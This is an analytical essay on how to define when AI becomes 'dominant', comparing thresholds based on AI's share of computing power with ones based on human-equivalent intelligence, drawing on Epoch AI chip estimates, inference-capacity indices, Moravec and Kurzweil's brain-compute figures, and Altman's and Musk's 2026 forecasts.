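# Defining when AI becomes dominant: share of computing power versus share of human-equivalent intelligence

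## What a threshold for AI dominance has to specify

Many forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) name a year in which AI will overtake the combined intelligence of humanity. Such a forecast depends on a dominance threshold, a stated condition for counting AI as dominant. The threshold can be set by the share of computing power that AI uses, or by the share of intelligence that it supplies, with its contribution converted into an equivalent number of humans. Some writers reject shares altogether and hold that AI becomes dominant when it controls what happens.

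In February 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a summit in New Delhi that "more of the world's intellectual capacity" could be "inside of data centers than outside of them" by the end of 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). In July Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX and its AI business, told The Economist that AI may "exceed the sum of human intelligence" in around five years, according to the transcript *Elon Musk on AI* (2026).

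Altman's and Musk's forecasts give different dates, and they may also concern different quantities. Nobody can tell, because neither man specified a unit. Altman did not define an amount of intellectual capacity, and Musk's interviewer asked him about daily life rather than how to add up intelligence. Adding it up is difficult because an IQ score ranks a person against other people, so the sum of two people's scores is meaningless.

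Claims that don't specify a unit are also hard to dispute. Nairametrics' *Elon Musk says AI could surpass all human intelligence within five years* (2026) quotes an objection from Jephte Ioudom, the founder of a data consultancy, that the human brain is complex and no two brains are the same. His objection is about whether machines can do what brains do, while Musk's claim is about total intelligence, so it is unclear how much they disagree.

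### Five choices

Anyone checking either claim when its date arrives must first settle five things. The table shows how fully each claim specifies them.

| What a threshold has to fix | Altman, February 2026 | Musk, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What is counted | "intellectual capacity", no unit | "intelligence", no unit |
| Out of what total | everything inside and outside data centres | AI and humans together, by implication |
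| Against which humans | no group named | all humans |
| The cut-off | more than half | more than half of the combined amount |
| Capacity or actual use | capacity | not stated |

A threshold has to specify what it counts, which could be chips, human-equivalents, work done or decisions. A warehouse of switched-off chips adds only to a count of chips. A program that approves every loan in a country might run on a single rack of machines, so it would add little to a count of chips but a lot to a count of decisions.

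A threshold also has to specify whether it measures AI's share of all thinking or its ability to outperform humans at particular tasks. Forbes India reported that Altman, in the same speech, described a system that could outperform executives at running a company and leading scientists at original research. Musk followed his remark about the sum by predicting that AI would be able to do almost everything better than humans. One excellent system could meet a standard based on performance while supplying a tiny fraction of the world's thinking. Most of that thinking could also come from a vast number of mediocre systems that don't outperform people at any of these tasks.

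The total against which AI's share is measured matters as much as the unit. Altman compared the capacity inside data centres with all the capacity outside them. Forbes India paraphrased this as a comparison with the capacity in human minds, which is a narrower total because phones, cars and office computers also sit outside data centres and some of them run AI. The paraphrase is probably closer to what Altman meant, but it would produce a different fraction.

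A threshold has to specify which humans AI is compared with. At Davos in January, Musk said that AI might be "smarter than any human" by the end of 2026 or the following year, and smarter than "all of humanity collectively" by about 2030 or 2031, according to NDTV (2026). The first comparison is with one person at a time and the second is with everyone at once. A threshold could also use a group in between, such as all workers or all researchers. Researchers are a small part of the population, so a supply of AI intelligence growing from a low base would match the researchers' supply well before it matched everyone's. A threshold based on everyone also has to specify whether infants and retired people count.

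A cut-off is the fraction at which the threshold takes effect. Write *A* for AI's amount and *H* for the humans' amount, in the same unit. "AI exceeds the sum of human intelligence" means *A* > *H*, which is the same condition as

*A* / (*A* + *H*) > 1/2.

AI holds a share *s* of the combined amount when the ratio of AI to human thinking, *A*/*H*, equals *s*/(1 − *s*). At a 10% share there is one unit of AI for every nine units of human thinking; at 50% the two are equal; at 90% there are nine units of AI for each human unit. If the human amount stays fixed, AI has to grow ninefold to go from 10% to 50%, and ninefold again to reach 90%. The word "dominant" doesn't specify a share, but half is the usual choice because above it there is more AI than human thinking.

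The last choice is whether to count what AI could do or what it does. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) makes this distinction for computing by separating the stock of suitable chips from the part of that stock used for AI work. The same choice arises for people, who can think for most of the roughly sixteen hours they are awake but are paid for perhaps eight. Counting every chip as if it ran day and night, while counting people only for their paid hours, biases the comparison toward AI.

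### The units

Most of the available numbers concern chips. AI chips are processors built for the large amounts of parallel arithmetic that AI needs, and each draws about as much power as a running countertop microwave, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes data on AI. In the field, "compute" means computing power, either as a stock of chips or as the operations they perform over some period.

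The smallest unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication. FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, is the rate at which a chip does these operations, just as speed is the rate at which a car covers distance.

AI chips come in many models, so analysts convert quantities of them to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same performance on a stated measure. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses the peak number of 8-bit operations per second, where "8-bit" describes how coarsely the chip rounds its numbers. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI chose the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024.

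Output is commonly measured in tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads or writes. A token is roughly three quarters of an English word, so a 750-word article is about 1,000 tokens.

Compute goes mainly into training, which produces a model, and inference, which runs the finished model to produce output. Training takes a lot of compute before anyone can use the model, and inference takes some each time the model runs. Developers also use compute for work that fits neither category well. Kumar and Manning list research experiments and making synthetic data, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) puts research in a separate category from training and inference. A threshold based on "compute used by AI" has to say whether all of this counts.

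The H100-equivalent is also an imprecise unit. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that chip designs are diverging, and that a single operation on one design may not match a single operation on another. A chip's performance at inference depends heavily on memory and on communication between chips, as well as on peak arithmetic speed. For that reason Jason Li of Epoch AI built an alternative index, which he describes in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026). It estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model works through long tasks, with about 262,000 tokens of earlier material in memory and about 1,000 new ones to process per request.

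Switching the index changes shares as well as totals. According to a Russian-language summary of the data, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up about half of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026 by peak 8-bit operations, and about 73% by the inference index. They would therefore pass a 60% threshold on the second measure but not the first, even though this comparison covers a single industry and doesn't yet include humans.

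### Stocks and flows

A stock is an amount that exists at a moment, and a flow is an amount that accumulates over a period. Installed chips are a stock, and the operations they perform or the tokens they produce in a year are flows. Similarly, the number of workers is a stock, and the hours they work in a year are a flow.

Getting from one to the other takes a short calculation:

operations in a year = peak operations per second × seconds in a year × fraction of the peak actually achieved.

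AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of rapid AI progress, lists the H100's marketed "total processing performance" as about 15,800. That figure is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits, so dividing by 8 gives about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so one H100 running at its peak all year would perform about 6 × 10²² operations, and at half its peak about 3 × 10²².

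The fraction in that formula is rarely known and never stays at one for long. In a test with the model Kimi K3, one of Nvidia's newest chips reached about half the throughput that Li's index assigned to it. Epoch AI's sales figures aim to cover chips that are delivered and ready to install, so some of the chips counted may not yet be running in any data centre.

Chip sales are also a flow, and are easy to mistake for the stock of installed computing power. The growth rate in Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* is for the computing power of the chips sold each quarter. The installed total can grow at a different rate, just as a town's car sales can double while the number of cars on its roads rises by a tenth.

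The numerator and denominator of a share must measure the same kind of thing. Dividing the tokens that AI produced last year by the number of people alive today gives tokens per person, which is not a share of anything.

### Two shares

The compute share is the fraction of some stated total of compute that AI uses or directs. In words:

compute share = compute that AI uses or directs ÷ all compute in the stated total.

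What a threshold based on computing power measures depends mostly on the stated total. The *Compute Forecast* counts only processors at least a quarter as efficient as an H100, and Epoch AI's sales data cover the five largest designers of dedicated AI chips. These limits are sensible for studying the AI industry, but they make poor denominators because nearly all the chips they include are there to run AI, so AI's share is close to 100% in any year. For the share to be informative, the total has to include something else, such as ordinary servers, personal computers and phones, or human brains with an assumed number of operations per second.

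The capability share is the fraction of the combined human and AI supply of intelligence, or of cognitive work, that AI provides:

capability share = AI's supply in human-equivalents ÷ (AI's supply in human-equivalents + the humans' supply).

A share of human-equivalent intelligence includes people in the denominator from the start. The difficulty is instead in the numerator, where whoever sets the threshold has to choose a conversion rate, the amount of compute or number of tokens that equals one human worker.

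The compute share and the capability share can change independently. If engineers halve the operations a model needs to do the same work, the capability share can rise while the compute share stays the same. If companies install many chips but use them for work of little value, the compute share rises and the capability share hardly changes.

### Legal thresholds are a different thing

AI laws and regulations also set thresholds in FLOP, which can cause confusion. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a class that includes models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. In the United States, the AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration issued near the end of its term, proposed requirements for models above 10²⁶ FLOP. About 160 H100s running for a year at the peak rate worked out above would perform 10²⁵ operations.

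Each of these rules classifies a single model by the compute used to train it. The rules do not compare that compute with a total, so the result cannot be a share of anything. They also ignore inference, so a model that nobody uses and a model that millions of people use every day get the same classification if their training took the same compute. Counting the models above the threshold does not solve these problems, because the count leaves out how many copies run and what they do.

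Kumar and Manning also examine a relative version, which would catch every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. This compares AI models with each other rather than with humans. The EU's AI Office can also raise or lower its threshold, which would reclassify models without changing how much computing AI uses or how much work it does.

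## The case for counting the computing power that AI controls

The main argument for setting a dominance threshold by computing power is that people who disagree about what intelligence is can still agree on a count of chips. An AI chip is a physical object with a published peak speed, so people can count the chips that run a language model without first deciding whether it understands what it writes or how it compares with a junior lawyer.

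Chips are also what economists call rival goods, meaning that one person's use takes them away from everyone else. While a chatbot is using a chip's full capacity, nobody can use that chip for a weather forecast. Trained models are not rival, because a company can copy one onto a thousand machines and still have the original. The number of copies is therefore a poor measure of how much AI is running, but the number of chips limits how many copies can run at once.

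Chip sales leave records too. Five companies design most of the world's AI chips, and Nvidia, the largest seller, reports its revenue from them every quarter. Even illegal sales leave traces. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers this consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. Large stocks of chips are also hard to hide because they need so much electricity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated that the chips it tracks draw over 10 gigawatts, around twice New York City's average consumption, before counting the power used by the rest of the servers and the buildings.

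### Three meanings of control

"The computing power that AI controls" can mean three different things, and they differ in how much data exists.

| Meaning | What counts as AI's | Out of what total | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of all computing | chips that run AI | every computer in the world | regular estimates for AI chips, but only old counts for everything else |
| Leading developers' share of AI chips | chips that a few AI companies use | all AI chips | estimates for the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025 |
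| Self-directed compute | chips running jobs that AI systems chose without human instruction | all AI chips, or all computing | outside Epoch AI's datasets |

These quantities can change independently. Suppose a social media company fills a new data centre with chips that run AI for selecting which posts people see. AI's share of all computing rises, while the leading developers' share of AI chips falls because the total has grown and they have no more chips than before. If engineers still decide what runs in the data centre, the amount of self-directed compute stays the same.

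Self-directed compute is the closest of these to what people usually mean by a machine being in control, and it is the hardest to measure. Epoch AI's datasets on the sale, ownership and use of chips assign chips to companies, but don't show whether an employee or a program started the job on a given chip. Spending on AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, is a slightly better measure. Epoch AI found that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices OpenAI charges developers, had recently been doubling about every month. But that figure also includes agents that do exactly what a researcher asked, so it mostly measures how much work people delegate.

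Measuring self-directed compute over time requires a definition of what counts as a human instruction. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to make a model run faster, and the agent starts 200 experiments overnight. All 200 count as self-directed if the test is whether a person approved each job, but none do if the test is whether a person set the goal. The company's logs might be enough to apply either test, but outsiders would need access to them.

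### How Epoch AI counts the chips

The number of AI chips is the numerator for AI's share of all computing and the denominator for the leading developers' share, so both depend on getting it right. Companies rarely publish how many chips they sell. For Nvidia, Epoch AI works backwards from revenue:

1. It takes Nvidia's reported revenue from computing products, which was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025.
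2. It divides this revenue among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia told investors. For example, Nvidia said that its Blackwell generation made up nearly 70% of data-centre computing revenue in the quarter to April 2025.
3. It divides the revenue for each model by an average price to get a number of chips. For the H100 and H200, which belong to Nvidia's earlier Hopper generation, it uses a range of $25,000 to $32,000 for 2024.
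4. It converts the chips to H100-equivalents using their peak 8-bit speeds, and adds them up.

The assumed price per chip has a large effect on the estimated number of chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI allocates about $126 billion of revenue to Hopper, which implies about 5 million chips at that price and 4.2 million at $30,000.

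Epoch AI then compared its totals with Huang's. Its model gave 4.3 million Hopper chips against his 4 million, and 2.54 million Blackwell chips against his 3 million. Epoch AI had raised its Hopper price estimates partly to fit Huang's figure, so the 15% shortfall on Blackwell is probably a better guide to how far off the method can be than the close match on Hopper.

Epoch AI has less data on the other designers. Google buys its TPU chips through the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's statements and divides it by an estimated price per chip. For Huawei, it relies on outside analysts. It is least confident about Amazon, where it has one disclosure from the company and evidence from a few large data centres. Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals run from about two-thirds of the central figure to 1.5 times it. With the stock growing 2.6-fold a year, an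 error of that size in the total would shift the date of a threshold by about five months.

### The total, and AI 2027's forecast

Epoch AI's first total for global AI compute, published on 8 January 2026, was more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that roughly 20 million had been sold by the end of 2025.

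Two other Epoch AI estimates together give a more recent total. Companies had sold about 12 million H100-equivalents by mid-2025. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates that the total, measured by peak 8-bit operations, grew 2.6-fold over the next twelve months. Multiplying the two gives about 31 million by mid-2026.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, predicted 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027, a tenfold rise from March 2025. The stock would have to grow about 2.2-fold a year for eighteen months to get there from 31 million. If it kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would reach about 130 million, so the forecast is on track and may turn out slightly low.

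Growth may slow. According to Epoch AI, the capacity that companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. It sees some signs of further slowing, though they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Spending could also limit growth. Epoch AI expects investment in AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output, and says rapid growth isn't guaranteed to continue after that.

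Press figures are hard to compare with the forecast because they often leave out the unit. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, cited Epoch AI for "about 20 million AI chips" in August 2026 and about 200 million by the end of 2028. If these are H100-equivalents, the world would reach 100 million in the spring of 2028, a few months after AI 2027's date. But 20 million is Epoch AI's H100-equivalent total for the end of 2025, so the article may have started from an old figure. If the article counted physical chips without adjusting for their speed, its projection can't be compared with AI 2027's.

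The forecast is also a total, so it only becomes a dominance threshold once somebody divides it by something.

### AI against all other computers

Calculating AI's share of the world's computing power requires an estimate of the total. Martin Hilbert and Priscila López estimated it for 1986 to 2007 in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (*Science*, 2011). They multiplied the estimated number of devices of each kind by the speed of a typical one. They found that by 2007 the world's general-purpose computers could carry out 6.4 × 10¹⁸ instructions per second, and that this capacity had been growing 58% a year.

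Hilbert and López compared this total with one human brain, which they estimated to produce at most about 10¹⁷ nerve impulses per second. The computers' total was 64 times higher, though they described the two as in the same ballpark. Taken literally, this would mean that in 2007 all the world's computers together did the work of 64 brains, when the population was about 6.6 billion. But an instruction isn't a nerve impulse, and a different conversion between computing and human thought would give a very different number.

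A current estimate of AI's share can start from the count of 20 million H100-equivalents, which at the H100's peak speed can perform about 4 × 10²² 8-bit operations per second. If general-purpose computing had kept growing 58% a year after 2007, it would have reached about 2.4 × 10²² instructions per second in 2025. If one operation counts as one instruction, AI's share of the combined total would have been about 62%, already past a cut-off of one half.

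That figure is too uncertain to use, because it relies on eighteen years of assumed growth, which could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If there is ten times as much ordinary computing as estimated, AI's share is 14%, and if there is a tenth as much, the share is 94%. An 8-bit operation is also a much coarser calculation than many of the instructions that Hilbert and López counted. AI's share of all computing is meaningful, but measuring it would require a new count of the world's phones, laptops and servers.

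### The leading developers' share

There is much better data on the share of AI chips that leading developers use, because both parts of the fraction are measured in the same unit. Developers can use chips without owning them. OpenAI and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, own very little of their hardware and rent the rest from cloud companies.

Epoch AI bases its estimate of OpenAI's computing power on electricity. OpenAI disclosed that its data-centre capacity was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts power into chips using the specifications of Nvidia's main AI chips and an assumed mix of those chips. For the end of 2025, this gives about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, at about 1.1 kilowatts of data-centre power each. As a check, Epoch AI divided the $16 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in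 2025 by plausible rental prices and got a broadly similar answer.

The other developers disclose less. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's computing power from a leaked internal OpenAI memo, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, and from evidence about an Amazon campus in Indiana that holds about 500,000 H100-equivalents for Anthropic. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs belong to companies with very large stocks of chips, and outsiders have to guess how many each lab gets. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which includes outside customers and some use of Google's own models.

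Epoch AI estimates each developer's computing power with a simulation that draws the uncertain inputs many times, and it reports the median with a 90% interval. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives medians for December 2025 of 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.62 million for xAI. The interval for Google DeepMind runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million, so Google DeepMind may have had more than OpenAI or much less.

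The share also depends on how many of the chips sold were running. Epoch AI didn't know this, so it assumed a delay between sale and use. The table shows the September medians adjusted for Epoch AI's delays.

| End of 2025 | H100-equivalents used | Share of the 20 million sold | Share if chips take three months to install (16 million running) | Share if they take six months (12 million running) |
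|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | 3.5 million | 18% | 22% | 30% |
| Those three plus Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs | 6.1 million | 31% | 38% | 51% |

The two right-hand columns match Epoch AI's own estimate that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had 20% to 30% of the world's operational AI compute. Epoch AI also judged that the five developers together probably had less than half. With a six-month delay and the later medians, their combined share is just above half, so whether they met a 50% threshold could depend on the assumed installation time.

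The evidence on delays is mixed. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, reported that installation took about three months in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year, which supports the lower shares. But Nvidia sometimes records a sale when it ships to a server manufacturer, before any cloud company receives the chips, which would lengthen the delay.

Shares of ownership are much higher. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. By country, 72% of the compute sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic. A threshold based on ownership would count those chips as xAI's, while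 one based on use would count them as Anthropic's.

The leading developers' share has a more basic flaw as a measure of AI dominance, because it shows how concentrated the AI industry is. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of AI compute, grow a third faster than the world as a whole, and use about 80% within five years. Yet AI would have no more computing power in that world than in one where a thousand smaller companies used the same chips, and people at OpenAI and Anthropic would still decide what to do with the chips.

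### Whether peak speed is the right unit

Every figure so far depends on weighting chips by their peak 8-bit speed, and critics of compute thresholds argue that this is the wrong weight. Peak speed is a poor guide to how much AI a chip can run because the chip spends much of its time waiting for data.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) shows why with the example of a rack of 72 Blackwell chips running Kimi K2.6, an open model with about a trillion parameters (the numbers set during training). The model first reads the prompt, which is mostly arithmetic because the chips can process the whole prompt in parallel. It then writes its answer one token at a time, and the chips have to fetch all the parameters from memory again for every token.

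At half a byte each, the parameters take up 500 gigabytes, and the rack's memory can deliver 576 terabytes per second. One pass therefore takes about 0.87 milliseconds, and an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 870 milliseconds however fast the arithmetic is. The chips can spread this cost over many users by serving them together. With *B* users, each sending 8,000 tokens and receiving 1,000, Epoch AI estimates

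time for one batch ≈ the larger of 1.5*B* and 869 + 0.5*B* milliseconds,

where the first term is arithmetic and the second is moving data. For 100 users the arithmetic takes 150 milliseconds and the data movement 919, so the arithmetic units sit idle more than 80% of the time. Only above about 870 users does arithmetic become the limit. Doubling the peak speed of this rack would do nothing for 100 users, although it would double the number of H100-equivalents.

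Agents need even more memory. An agent that works on a large program for hours builds up a long record of what it has read and done. The chips keep a processed form of this record, called a cache, so that the model doesn't have to reread everything at each step. By Epoch AI's figures, Kimi K2.6's cache takes about 35 kilobytes per token, so the cache for a record of 262,000 tokens takes about 9 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, enough for eight such caches if it stored nothing else. A GB300, from the later part of the Blackwell generation, has about 288 gigabytes. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, adds that data centres have to move these caches between machines or send each request to a machine that already holds the right one, so the links between chips matter too.

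### The Inference Performance Index

Li's Inference Performance Index, which Epoch AI published in November 2026, is meant to include all of this. The calculation starts with a standard agent request that has a long record already in the cache. Li estimates how many of these requests each type of chip can serve at the same time, based on its arithmetic speed, the size and speed of its memory, its links to other chips and its ability to do very low-precision arithmetic. He scores the result against a GB300, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026). He then multiplies each score by the number of chips sold and adds the results to get a world total.

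Scores on this index differ greatly from peak speeds. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, one GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200 on the index, but a much smaller advantage in peak 8-bit operations. Blackwell's share of the world total therefore rises from about 50% by peak speed to about 73% on the index. Later Blackwell chips account for 47 of those 73 points and earlier ones for 26. Google's TPUv7 has about 14%.

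The two percentages imply that Blackwell chips can run about 2.7 times as many agents per unit of peak speed as the rest of the world's AI chips. Much of the reason is that Nvidia gave Blackwell chips more memory and mostly sells them in racks of 72 with fast connections, while the older chips in the total can't use all their arithmetic capacity on this kind of job.

The world's capacity for running agents also grew faster than peak compute between mid-2025 and mid-2026, rising 4.6-fold on the index while peak compute rose 2.6-fold. The 90% interval for the 4.6-fold figure is 4.2 to 5.1, but it accounts only for uncertainty about how many chips of each type companies sold, not about whether the standard job is the right one.

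Measured capacity depends heavily on the job chosen as the standard. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimated that if the world's Blackwell chips all ran Kimi K2.6, they could write 20 billion tokens per second with prompts of 8,000 tokens but only 500 million with prompts of 128,000, a forty-fold difference. Capacity also depends on the speed each user gets. Nexithon Technologies quotes industry tests in which Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system produced about 49,000 tokens per second with 1,536 requests at once, but only about 32 for each user. With five requests, the total fell to about 800 and each user got 161. A buyer who wanted fast answers and one who wanted cheap ones would therefore disagree about the machine's capacity. Artificial Analysis' *All articles* describes a rival unit that tries to deal with this by fixing a minimum speed per agent and counting how many agents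 a system can serve per megawatt.

In the test on Kimi K3, a GB300 reached only about half of the predicted throughput. This is a large error, but it wouldn't change the shares if every chip fell short by the same proportion. The test covered only one type of chip, so it can't show whether the shortfalls differ, but there is some reason to think they do. When Epoch AI fitted its earlier model to 111 real runs, it found that chips reached about 65% of their theoretical arithmetic speed but only about 30% of their theoretical memory speed. A chip that scores well because of its fast memory would then lose more in practice than one that scores well because of its fast arithmetic. The index also doesn't account for how mature each chip's software is.

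### Fixing the unit in advance

Supporters of a compute threshold can reply that any unit works as long as everyone agrees on it beforehand. A metre is an arbitrary length, but people can still use it to tell which of two fences is longer. If a threshold specifies peak 8-bit operations, people can check later whether the world has reached it, even if a better index has appeared since.

I think this reply succeeds against the complaint that nobody could ever settle a compute threshold.

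Li's index does less to answer the complaint that the result depends on the unit chosen. Epoch AI estimates that by 2025 most of OpenAI's compute came from Blackwell chips, so OpenAI's share of AI compute would probably be higher on Li's index than by peak speed, even with the same chips.

The index also can't replace peak speed for every purpose. Phones and office servers are too slow to run a large model on Li's standard requests at a useful pace, so they would score close to zero, and AI's share of all computing would be nearly 100% because of how the index is defined. Peak operations per second is a cruder measure, but it works for every computer.

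The gap between the two units may also shrink. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity for running agents as those sold a year earlier. That is less than the 4.6-fold growth of the whole stock, so Epoch AI expects the index to grow more slowly. Capacity per chip rose eightfold from the H200 to the GB300, but in Li's model it rises only about 2.2-fold from the GB300 to Vera Rubin.

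## The case for counting human-equivalent intelligence

Chips improve each year, but AI models have improved much faster. At the end of 2022, OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for a model in its GPT-3.5 series. Less than three years later, a smaller model that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, cost about $0.04 per million. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) infer from these prices that the cost of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year. Altman has given the same rate, according to the newsletter The AI Corner.

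Better hardware explains little of this fall. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the improvement in computing per dollar at about 1.35-fold a year, or 2.5-fold over three years. The price fell 500-fold, so the remaining 200-fold must have come from better models and software, and perhaps from thinner profit margins. A data centre with the same chips could therefore do far more cognitive work at the end of the period than at the start.

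The main argument for counting human-equivalents is that people worry about or hope for AI dominance because of the research, advice and decisions machines might supply, and chips matter only as a means to those.

Counting human-equivalents also avoids having to estimate how many operations a brain performs, which a compute share that includes people requires. A capability share converts machines into human-equivalents by comparing their work with people's. For example, a hospital can measure how many scans a program reads to a radiologist's standard without knowing how either of them does it.

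### The formula

Let *N* be the number of AI workers running at one time, *q* the quality and speed of each relative to a person, and *H* the number of people in the comparison group. Then

capability share = (*N* × *q*) / (*N* × *q* + *H*).

*N* depends on how much computing one AI worker needs, and *H* depends on whom the threshold counts. *q* combines speed with quality, so an AI worker that is ten times as fast as a person but produces usable work only one time in twenty has a *q* of 0.5.

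Suppose a laboratory employs 100 researchers and runs 400 copies of a model, each doing a quarter of what a researcher does in the same time (*q* = 0.25). The copies are worth 400 × 0.25 = 100 researchers, so AI's capability share is 100/200, or 50%. Without buying any chips, the laboratory switches to a better model with a *q* of 0.5, and the share rises to 200/300, or 67%. Its engineers then halve the computing that each copy needs, so the same chips run 800 copies and the share reaches 400/500, or 80%.

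The formula measures what the AI workers could do if all of them had useful work.

### Brains as the unit

Early versions of the argument measured human-equivalents in hardware, because no machine yet did anything like a person's general work. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot-vision programs already did a similar job. He estimated that the retina makes about a million edge and motion detections ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take about a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching a whole brain would take about 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

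Moravec expected a computer this fast to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s, and he was nearly right. At the H100's 2024 price, $1,000 bought roughly 6 to 8 × 10¹³ 8-bit operations per second, not counting the rest of the machine. But $1,000 worth of chip doesn't do a person's job. By Moravec's figure, an H100 equals about twenty brains whether it runs a model from 2022 or 2026.

Moravec thought that software would follow hardware. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, had instead believed that existing computers were fast enough and the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. In a published exchange (Hanson and Moravec, 1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether Moravec, given his own view, would endorse giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing all the rest.

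In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast when $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of one human brain and when it would buy that of the whole human race. *Ray Kurzweil -- Moore's law extrapolations* (2004), by A Little Ludwig Goes Long Way, gives the dates as 2023 and 2049. Going from one brain to about 8 billion in 26 years means that computing per dollar grows about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, each date would slip by less than three years if a brain needed ten times as much computing as Kurzweil assumed.

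If one brain's worth of computing cost $1,000 in 2023, as on Kurzweil's schedule, 8 billion brains' worth cost $8 trillion, and at the same rate of improvement the price would be about $600 billion in 2026. Epoch AI expects companies to invest nearly $1 trillion this year in AI chips and data centres. So on Kurzweil's schedule the industry could already afford hardware to match every human brain, yet AI plainly doesn't do as much thinking as humanity. Either a brain is equivalent to far more computing than he assumed or the software is lagging, and we can't determine which by counting hardware.

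Kurzweil's later forecasts are about ability. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he expects AI to do everything any human can do by 2029, and he expects people to multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by 2045 by merging with machines. A capability share couldn't be calculated after such a merger, because nobody could say which thinking belongs in *N* × *q* and which in *H*.

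### Altman's forecast

Altman's claim about the end of 2028 was more hedged than much of the coverage suggested. In his speech of 19 February 2026, according to the transcript on Dailymotion, he introduced it with "If we are right" and added that "of course we could be wrong", though he thought it deserved serious consideration. Outlook Business reported the second caveat, but the quotation in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years* (2026) starts after the first.

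The condition refers to a forecast Altman had just made, that early versions of "true superintelligence" may be only a couple of years away, so he was describing what would follow if models became far more capable.

Altman gave no unit in the speech, but he had come closer to one two months earlier in an interview with Kantrowitz (2025), *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win*. He guessed that an AI company might be producing around 10 trillion tokens a day. He then predicted, as quoted in *Output per frontier AI model*, that one company's models would output more tokens per day than "all of humanity put together", and later ten and a hundred times as many.

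Thompson (2026), who tracks AI models on his website, estimated how many tokens humanity produces each day in speech and writing. He took 13,000 spoken words per person per day from a 2024 study of about 2,200 people and added 3,000 for writing. At 1.33 tokens per word and 8.3 billion people, the total is about 176 trillion tokens a day. In February he projected that all AI models combined would pass this total by June 2026, and that a single company would do so by January 2027.

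If Altman's "intellectual capacity" meant tokens, AI might have passed the threshold about two and a half years before his date, but he probably meant something more demanding. Thompson's comparison also includes the reasoning that a model writes out on the way to an answer, which by his figures multiplies the tokens per query by 10 to 40, but leaves out everything people think but don't say or write. If silent thinking were worth ten times as much as speech and writing, AI would pass the threshold about a year later at the tenfold annual growth that Thompson assumes.

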